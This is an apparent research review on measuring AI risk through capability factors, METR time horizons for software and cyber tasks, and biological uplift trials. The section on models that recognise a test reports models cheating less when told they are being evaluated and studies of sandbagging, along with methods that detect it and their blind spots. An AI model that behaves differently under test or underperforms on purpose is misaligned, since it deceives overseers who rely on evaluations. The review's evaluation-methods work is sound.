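If one general capability explained scores in all three risk domains (cyber, biology and autonomy), the minimum shared set of metrics could be very small. A government could track an index of general capability and use the domain tests as occasional checks. No published study appears to have tested this by giving the same models dangerous-capability tests in all three domains and looking for a common factor.

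Of the three, autonomy has the best evidence. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with METR's time horizons for software tasks and found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison was 62%.

Cyber and biology have a less direct link to the index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's benchmarks fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Hacking probably draws on coding and agentic skill, and biology questions draw on knowledge, but no group is devoted to attacks or weapons. The correlations in HarmBench don't fill this gap, because they concern models' refusals rather than their abilities.

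In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore appear to make progress on safety by building a more capable model.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts.

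Most capability benchmarks did not measure clearly separate traits. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge correlated with each other about as well as tests within each group did. This resembles the jangle fallacy, in which nearly the same thing is treated as two because it has two names. By contrast, safety tests of the same concept often correlated only weakly. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another.

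Some of those correlations with capability were negative, with more capable models tending to do worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks. A general capability factor can therefore correlate positively or negatively with safety.

The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a safety test can end up measuring capability. For example, a model is told only that two people go to the gym, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might get this wrong, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

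### Why correlated scores can mislead

All these results are based on correlations across models, and general improvement over time can produce such correlations by itself. The six models in this example are invented.

| Model | Year | Cyber score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 2025 | 55 | 45 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

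Across all six models, the correlation between the cyber and biology scores is 0.89, the same as between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But within each year, the model with the higher cyber score has the lower biology score. The overall correlation is high only because newer models improved at both. A government that used the cyber score to judge which 2026 model posed the greater biological risk would choose the wrong one.

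The same problem could affect the correlation between the Epoch index and time horizons. Both have risen steeply over the years, so they would correlate across old and new models even if they were only weakly related among models released in the same month.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that standard factor analysis often extracts a dominant "capability" factor that largely reflects model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, and this pattern has no close equivalent in the human populations for which psychologists developed the method. Kearns built an alternative that accounts for size separately. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than standard factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

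The factors researchers find also depend on which models they include. In the invented table, a study of all six models would find one strong factor, but a study of only the 2026 models would find a trade-off. Real samples are also uneven, with 36 of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study coming from Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so those 36 provide less information than 36 unrelated models would.

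Some evidence suggests that such results can be stable. Desai and colleagues analyzed models released before and after October 2024 separately and reached similar conclusions for both groups. Splitting the models this way reduces the influence of release date but does not remove it. They also acknowledge that their comparisons between concepts don't account for general ability. They suggest subtracting the main common factor from every benchmark and then checking whether tests of the same concept still agree.

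Even a correlation that passes these checks describes only the models that developers have built so far. Suppose cyber and biology scores rise together because every developer trains on the same broad collection of text. If one developer then removes most virology papers from its training data, its next model could be excellent at hacking and poor at virology. A regulator that had dropped its biology test as redundant would not notice the difference, and would also miss a model trained specifically on virology.

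### Separating the trait from the method

Scores on two tests may also correlate because the tests use the same method. A model that is good at eliminating wrong options will do well on multiple-choice questions about both hacking and viruses, even if it can't use either kind of knowledge.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a study design that separates the two explanations. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations between all the tests. Two tests of the same trait should agree even when their methods differ, and more closely than two tests of different traits that share a method.

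A small version for AI safety would need a multiple-choice test and a practical test in both cyber and biology, and every model would take all four. The practical cyber test could be a cyber range, and the practical biology test could be laboratory planning tasks that the model carries out with software tools. The table gives invented correlations for three possible results.

| Pair of tests | What they share | If the method matters most | If the domain matters most | If one general ability matters most |
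|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber questions and biology questions | Method | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Cyber practical and biology practical | Method | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Cyber questions and cyber practical | Domain | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Biology questions and biology practical | Domain | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Cyber questions and biology practical | Neither | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Cyber practical and biology questions | Neither | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

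In the first result, the two question tests agree far better with each other than with the practical tests in their own domains. A developer that reported only multiple-choice scores would report one skill twice and provide little evidence about either risk. In the second, questions would be a reasonable and much cheaper substitute for practical tests. A single general capability would produce the third result, but a mixture of old and new models would too, so the researchers would have to compare models of similar age and size.

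No study of this kind appears to have been published for cyber and biology. Researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's design to language models, but mainly to study personality. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses it to compare two personality questionnaires, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with ratings of the models' behavior on tasks. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a version for language model evaluation in general. For example, a tester might ask about the same idiom in English and in Bengali.

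Desai and colleagues' study comes closest to the design, although existing benchmarks don't cover every combination of concept and method. The study covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three scoring formats: multiple choice, free responses checked for an exact match, and free responses scored by a language model. They estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the agreement between two benchmarks. A shared format contributed about twice as much as a shared concept (0.275 compared with 0.138).

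The main divide was between tests that used a language model as judge and the rest. When Desai and colleagues reduced format to that one distinction, the estimated effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. This makes it more plausible that the three factors in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study partly reflect the judges used.

One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests, apparently because of its format alone. Choosing the safe option from a list may have little to do with refusing a real request.

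These results don't show how strong the effect would be for dangerous capabilities. Desai and colleagues included only tests in which a model gives a single response, so they left out cyber ranges and other long practical tasks. The gap between answering questions and completing a 32-step attack could well be larger than the gap between two ways of scoring a short answer.

A proper study would need many models. With 30 models, a true correlation of 0.45 would typically have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.70, and one of 0.85 an interval of about 0.71 to 0.93, so 30 would be just enough to tell the first result in the table from the second. Running 30 models on a cyber range is expensive but possible. A laboratory trial with human participants for each model would not be practical, so the example uses planning tasks for biology. Researchers would need to check those tasks against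 real laboratory work.

### Models that recognise a test

Every method described so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, weakens that assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

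Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an easy way to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour had very different effects on the two.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
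|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the newer model cheated about 60% as often as the older one; with it, about 13% as often. Both comparisons use the same task, but they suggest very different amounts of improvement in the newer model. The experiment used one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

In Anthropic's own audits, a judge reviews readings of the model's internal activity and decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed in those cases. Nobody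 can correct the scores without that information.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that it had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously (summarised by the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026).

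Both behaviours tend to make a model look safer than it is. Hiding its hacking skill lowers its cyber score, and behaving especially well because it has noticed the test lowers its cheating rate. The bias could also differ between domains. A cyber range with no defenders or ordinary users may be easy to recognise as a simulation, whereas a biology question may look like something a student would ask. A model could then score the same in both domains even if it is more capable in one of them.

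Test recognition could itself create a latent factor. If some models become more cautious whenever they notice a test, they would refuse more on every refusal benchmark. Scores would then correlate across benchmarks, and factor analysis would find a common trait. That trait would partly reflect how well models spot tests, not how they treat requests from real users.

### Detecting deliberate changes in behaviour

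Item response theory offers a partial check, because it predicts which questions a model should pass. Suppose a model has an ability of 0 and answers two questions with a discrimination of 2, an easy one with a difficulty of −1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. It has an 88% chance of passing the easy question and about a 2% chance of passing the hard one. Passing only one of them gives a score of 50% either way, but the model has about an 87% chance of passing only the easy question and about a 0.2% chance of passing only the hard one. Many such unlikely results in one set of answers suggest that the model is not responding normally.

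Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or on only some. They set the test to flag 10% of normal models by mistake.

| When the model was extra cautious | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only on the type of harm where it was weakest | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
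| On every question | 35% |

The method works poorly when a model changes its behaviour on every question, because its answers then look like those of a normal but stricter model. A second check, which compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

These rates are encouraging, but they come from models that were following an instruction to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch. The experiment also did not cover models pretending to be bad at hacking, which is different from excessive caution on a refusal test.

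False alarms would be a problem if sandbagging were rare. If 20 of 1,000 models were sandbagging on selected questions, the first check would flag about 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 normal models. Only about one in six flagged models would be sandbagging, so a flag would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove sandbagging.

The second check needs a trustworthy earlier estimate of the same model's ability, which testers don't have for an unreleased model. Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't help much, because developers expect the two to differ.

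The researchers used 196 separate HarmBench questions, and a version with 100 worked about as well. A practical test such as a cyber range is harder to analyze this way because it has far fewer independent tasks. A model usually can't attempt the later steps of an attack until it has completed the earlier ones. If it stops at step 16, a tester can't tell from its score whether it couldn't go further or chose not to.

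## Human working time as a common unit of task difficulty

Item response theory puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but its units have no everyday meaning, so a government learns little from hearing that a model has an ability of 2. METR instead measures difficulty in human working time, which is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. The same unit could describe a cyber attack or a laboratory problem, provided that an hour of work on one is comparable to an hour of work on the other.

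### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. METR leaves out failed attempts. When several people finish a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable human times, METR relies mostly on expert estimates.

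The model then tries each task several times, and each try either passes or fails. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

- t is the time the task takes a human.
- h is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. This is the 50% time horizon.
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

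This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty, except that the steepness is set for each model rather than each task. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 hour to 2 is the same size step as going from 10 hours to 20.

Suppose the fit gives model A a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.5, and model B a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1.

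| Human time for the task | Model A's chance of success | Model B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 59% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 11% |

Model A has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and model B has one of 2 hours. At 80% the order reverses, with 15 minutes for A and 30 for B. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This gives 4 × 1/16 of an hour for A and 2 × 1/4 of an hour for B. Model A completes more of the long tasks than model B but fails more of the short ones.

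Something similar happened in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates at the time, in which xAI's Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's o3 (1 hour 50 minutes versus 1 hour 32 minutes). But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, 20 minutes, so Grok 4 was behind both. A developer could have called either Grok 4 or o3 the more capable model by choosing which horizon to report.

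A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its record improves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

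A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 2-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every 2-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

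### From a seven-month trend to a saturated suite

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the metric in March 2025, they used about 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

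METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite, and kept the metric's name and formula.

The enlarged suite was soon nearly saturated. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to the near-saturation of the suite. A few tasks now strongly affect the estimate. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes.

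METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Two models with horizons of 20 and 40 hours on this suite may therefore be equally capable.

METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they are scored by people instead of an automatic check. A trend line that runs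 from the old tasks to these would therefore combine automatic scoring with human judgment.

### Time horizons in other domains

The 2025 paper covered mostly software and research tasks. METR soon applied the same idea to other benchmarks, using a method that needs less detailed data. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all had horizons ranging from 50 to more than 200 minutes, with doubling times of 2 to 6 months. METR cautions that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

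Models have much shorter horizons on tasks that involve seeing or moving. In a January note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

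*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-described rough research note, gave the first independent estimate for cyber attacks. Peters ran models on five cyber benchmarks with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every 5 months. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), listed the weaknesses of this work: models got one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

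In 2026 the safety research firm Lyptus Research repeated the exercise with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of roughly 3 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, gives the figure as 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months measured from 2019, and every 5.7 months measured from 2024.

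AISI estimated in November 2025 that the 50% and 80% horizons on its own cyber suite were both doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend. AISI says its horizons apply only to tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite".

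| Estimate | Tasks | Source of the human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | 228 tasks, mostly software, machine learning and cyber | Contractors, with estimates for most of the long tasks | About 12 hours | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| Peters, July 2025 | Five cyber benchmarks | Largely AI-assisted estimates, anchored to competition times | 6 minutes | 5 months |
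| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | Study with ten security professionals | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Its own cyber suite | Expert times, some measured and some estimated | Trend given for the 80% horizon | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The nearest figure for biology in METR's comparison comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The figure is the time a scientist would need to answer questions that a model gets right about half the time. It combines all three sciences, and answering written questions is very different from growing a virus. Developers' virology tests report the percentage of correct answers, and their trials with people report uplift, so neither gives a result in hours that could be compared with the cyber and software figures.

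### Whose hour it is

The two cyber horizons in the table, 6 minutes and about 3 hours, differ by a factor of 32, or five doublings. The leading models in the second study came out about eight months after those in the first. With a doubling time of 5 months, the horizon would have grown from 6 minutes to only about 18 in that period. Progress may have sped up, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks, the human times and the computing budgets.

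One such difference is who set the human times. Many of Peters's estimates rested on "first blood" times from competitions, which record how long the first team took to solve a problem. If that team needs ten minutes and a typical expert needs an hour, a model that solves the problem gets credit for a ten-minute task under first-blood timing and a one-hour task under typical-expert timing. Peters agreed, in reply to a reader, that this could be a significant reason the cyber horizons were so much shorter than METR's software horizons.

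METR's times probably err in the opposite direction. Its contractors average about five years of relevant experience, but they come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. METR therefore thinks its times overestimate how long the same work takes a professional who already knows the project. The *Security Forecast* from the forecasting project AI 2027 uses a team instead of an individual, defining a "hacking horizon" by the time a top professional team of five would take. An hour for that team is up to five hours of labour, so a one-hour hacking horizon and a one-hour software horizon describe very different amounts of work.

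Laboratory work adds another difficulty, because much of it is waiting. If a scientist spends 30 minutes preparing a cell culture, leaves it for 48 hours, and then spends 30 minutes checking it, the task takes 49 hours but only 1 hour of work. Counting all 49 hours would make a simple procedure look harder than anything in METR's suite. Counting only the work is closer to METR's practice, since METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But working time would still include both thinking and handling equipment, and a language model can do only the thinking.

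Rules for partial success also affect the measured time horizon. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, so a model that reliably completes the first half of a 20-hour attack and then gets stuck would fail that task every time. If the tester divided the same attack into ten two-hour stages and started the model at the beginning of each, the model might pass five of them. For the same model, the first design suggests a horizon well below 20 hours, and the second suggests a horizon of about 2 hours.

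The computing budget can change a model's time horizon by as much as the choice of people timed on the tasks. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, while Lyptus Research and AISI set fixed limits. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that raising the limit to 10 million tokens lengthened one model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

These differences make it hard to compare even a single model across domains. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite and about 3 hours on the Lyptus cyber tasks, but it may not be four times better at software than at hacking. A larger token budget might close most of that gap, and the lower end of METR's confidence interval is 5.3 hours. The gap between software and visual computer use is a factor of 40 to 100, which no plausible error in the human times would explain, so models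 do seem to be much worse at using a screen.

The two domains also overlap, because METR's general suite contains cybersecurity tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that most of the few 2-to-4-hour tasks in the original version came from hacking competitions. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's general horizon by training it on such competitions. The general horizon and a separate cyber horizon would then partly measure the same skill.

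### Hours of real work, and harm

Unlike most jobs, the tasks METR chose are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. OpenAI observed that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours a job takes. The METR researcher who wrote the January note still does not know why.

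Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same objection with figures from inside two developers. At 80% success, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam did not measure the benchmark figures directly but inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of general capability. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than METR's usual margin of error, and it concerns software and research, where researchers have studied the metric most.

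Even if an hour meant the same in every domain, equal time horizons would not imply equal danger. A time horizon bears mainly on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one of three factors Anterola and colleagues multiply to get expected harm. A shorter task can even be more dangerous than a longer one. A virologist might need 20 minutes to explain why someone's culture keeps dying and 20 hours to write a survey of published research on the same virus, but the 20-minute answer could be more useful to a person trying to make a weapon. A rule that required stronger safeguards once a model reached an eight-hour horizon would therefore take effect much too late for some biological tasks and needlessly early for most software tasks.

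### When a trend survives bad timing

METR's main defence is that the growth of the horizon matters more than its exact length. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not change the growth rate. Suppose a model has a horizon of 1 hour and its successor, a year later, has one of 4 hours. The horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, or once every 6 months. If all of METR's contractors took twice as long as real experts, the correct horizons would be 30 minutes and 2 hours, and the doubling time would still be 6 months.

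A re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It varied how METR handles the human times. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and assuming a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The defence fails if the error changes with the length of the task. In the same example, suppose the one-hour tasks really take an hour but the four-hour tasks take only two. The horizon has doubled once in a year, not twice. This could happen in METR's data, because people completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are estimates. METR's analyst found that an estimate typically falls within a factor of 4 of the true time, and thinks the times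 for most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates. There may also be a bias in the other direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Such errors matter less over long periods than short ones. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were half as long as METR estimates, progress across the whole range would be 12 doublings instead of 13, and the long-run doubling time would be only about 8% longer. But over a single recent year with three apparent doublings, the same error would leave two, making the doubling time 6 months instead of 4. The long-run trend is therefore much more reliable than any claim that progress has recently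 sped up, and METR researcher Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Forecasts are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves that match METR's past results equally well but give very different forecasts.

A constant error also cancels only within one domain. If cyber researchers time competition winners and METR times contractors, each trend can be accurate, but the two horizons can't be compared. Comparing doubling times avoids that problem, and recent estimates for cyber and software are similar, at roughly 4 to 6 months. But doubling times also depend on how much harder tasks get for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a small improvement can carry a model's horizon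 through that range. If cyber tasks have a similar range at a different length, the same improvement could double a model's horizon in one domain and barely change it in the other.

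## Uplift trials

Uplift trials try to measure directly what a person can do with a model's help, which is what company thresholds for biological risk mostly concern. A time horizon, by contrast, describes what a model can do alone.

### How a trial works

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to a group that works with a model or to a control group that has only ordinary tools, such as web search. Graders who don't know which group each person was in then score the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the most skilled people all end up in one group. But participants know whether they have a model, so those without one may give up sooner.

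Five choices determine what the comparison estimates: who takes part, which tools the control group has, what the task is, how graders measure the outcome, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Changing any of them can change the result for the same model. Claude Opus 4, for example, has two published uplift figures, neither of which measures its uplift in general. It raised scores by a factor of 2.53 in Anthropic's attack-planning trial and a factor of 1.82 in a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol. The first trial had groups of 8 to 10 contractors, who had up to two days and a version of Claude without safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

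### Ratios, differences and odds

The size of an uplift also depends on how researchers summarise the two groups' results. The table compares two invented trials.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points | 2.1 |
| Second trial | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 2.3 |

The ratio of success rates is larger in the first trial, but the difference is larger in the second, where 20 more people per 100 succeed with the model than without it, compared with 5 more in the first. The odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group, is also larger in the second trial.

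The difference in success rates is more useful to someone who knows roughly how many people will try, because multiplying it by that number gives the number of extra successes. The ratio is more useful when the task is one of several stages that must all succeed, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Developers use different measures of uplift in their decision rules. Anthropic decided in advance that more than a doubling of the mean score in its protocol trial would be an important signal. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon team (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required a statistically significant increase of at least 10% of the measure's full range. If a model raised the average score from 6 to 13 out of 100, the score would more than double but rise only 7 points, so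 the result would meet Anthropic's rule and fail Amazon's. A rise from 50 to 70 would be large enough for Amazon's rule but not for Anthropic's.

Readers can also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with language models, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

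### Why twice the score is not twice the chance

In its protocol trial, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step procedure for reconstructing a virus, with no lab work. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card (the report released with the model) gives results for three models. In the table, each control-group score is the assisted score divided by the published ratio.

| Model | Mean score with the model | Control group's mean score | Ratio | Difference | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
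|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 gave only slightly more uplift than Opus 4 when measured by the ratio, but nearly 50% more when measured by the difference. The two measures diverge because the control group also did better in the later trial, in which everyone had four days instead of two. Scores can't exceed 1, so if a control group averaged more than 0.5, no model could double that score.

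A protocol's score also doesn't measure its chance of working. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit but also counted critical failures, errors that would each probably ruin the procedure. A protocol with six such errors and one with eight would both fail if someone followed them exactly, even if one scored much higher. If the person instead had a 50% chance of noticing and fixing each error, the chance of fixing all of them would be about 1.6% with six errors and 0.4% with eight, a fourfold difference. The ratio between two protocols' scores can therefore be larger or smaller than the ratio between their chances of working.

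The ratio also depends on how many easy points are available. If one group averages 34 points out of 100 and the other 67, the ratio is 1.97. Adding 20 points that everyone earns would raise the averages to 54 and 87 out of 120 and lower the ratio to 1.61, without any change in what the model contributed.

Anthropic's text gives no confidence interval for 1.82 or 1.97. Anthropic reports in its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 in the control group. If we assume that individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.6. A result just below 2 is therefore weak evidence that the true uplift is below 2.

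For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the ratio and based its new benchmark on the average number of critical failures. The 12 participants using that model averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. The earlier rules also treated an average below 4.5 as an important signal, so the Mythos Preview result would have met that threshold, but it did not meet the new benchmark of 1.8. Anthropic justified the stricter benchmark by noting that the task concerns a known, published protocol. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical failures.

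### From attack plans to a physical laboratory

RAND's 2024 study, an early trial summarised by Gupta and colleagues, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then judged how viable the plans were, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time). With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The models it used dated from the summer of 2023.

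Amazon's study was much larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In all but the nuclear scenario, most participants had taken a relevant college course but none had completed a degree in the field. For the biology scenario, 90 people wrote plans using web search and 49 used a pre-release model. Half of the web search group, 45 people, returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. Amazon would call the uplift material only if there was a large enough improvement in both the plans written from scratch and the revised plans.

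Only the radiological scenario met that rule. Reviewers nevertheless rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of biology cases and 69% of chemistry cases. Good instructions are therefore not enough to show uplift, perhaps because people can find some of the same information elsewhere or fail to use what they get. In at least one scenario, the effects on new and revised plans were both significant but in opposite directions. The revision results are harder to interpret because nobody revised a plan without the model, and an extra day of work could explain some of the change. Amazon added safeguards before the model's wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

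Zhang and colleagues used questions and computer tasks instead of attack plans. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, while 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks either with or without them. Assignment was only partly random. Participants with models did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology exercise, they averaged 53% and the control group averaged 58%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in that exercise had received the key scientific paper, which probably reduced how much the models could help.

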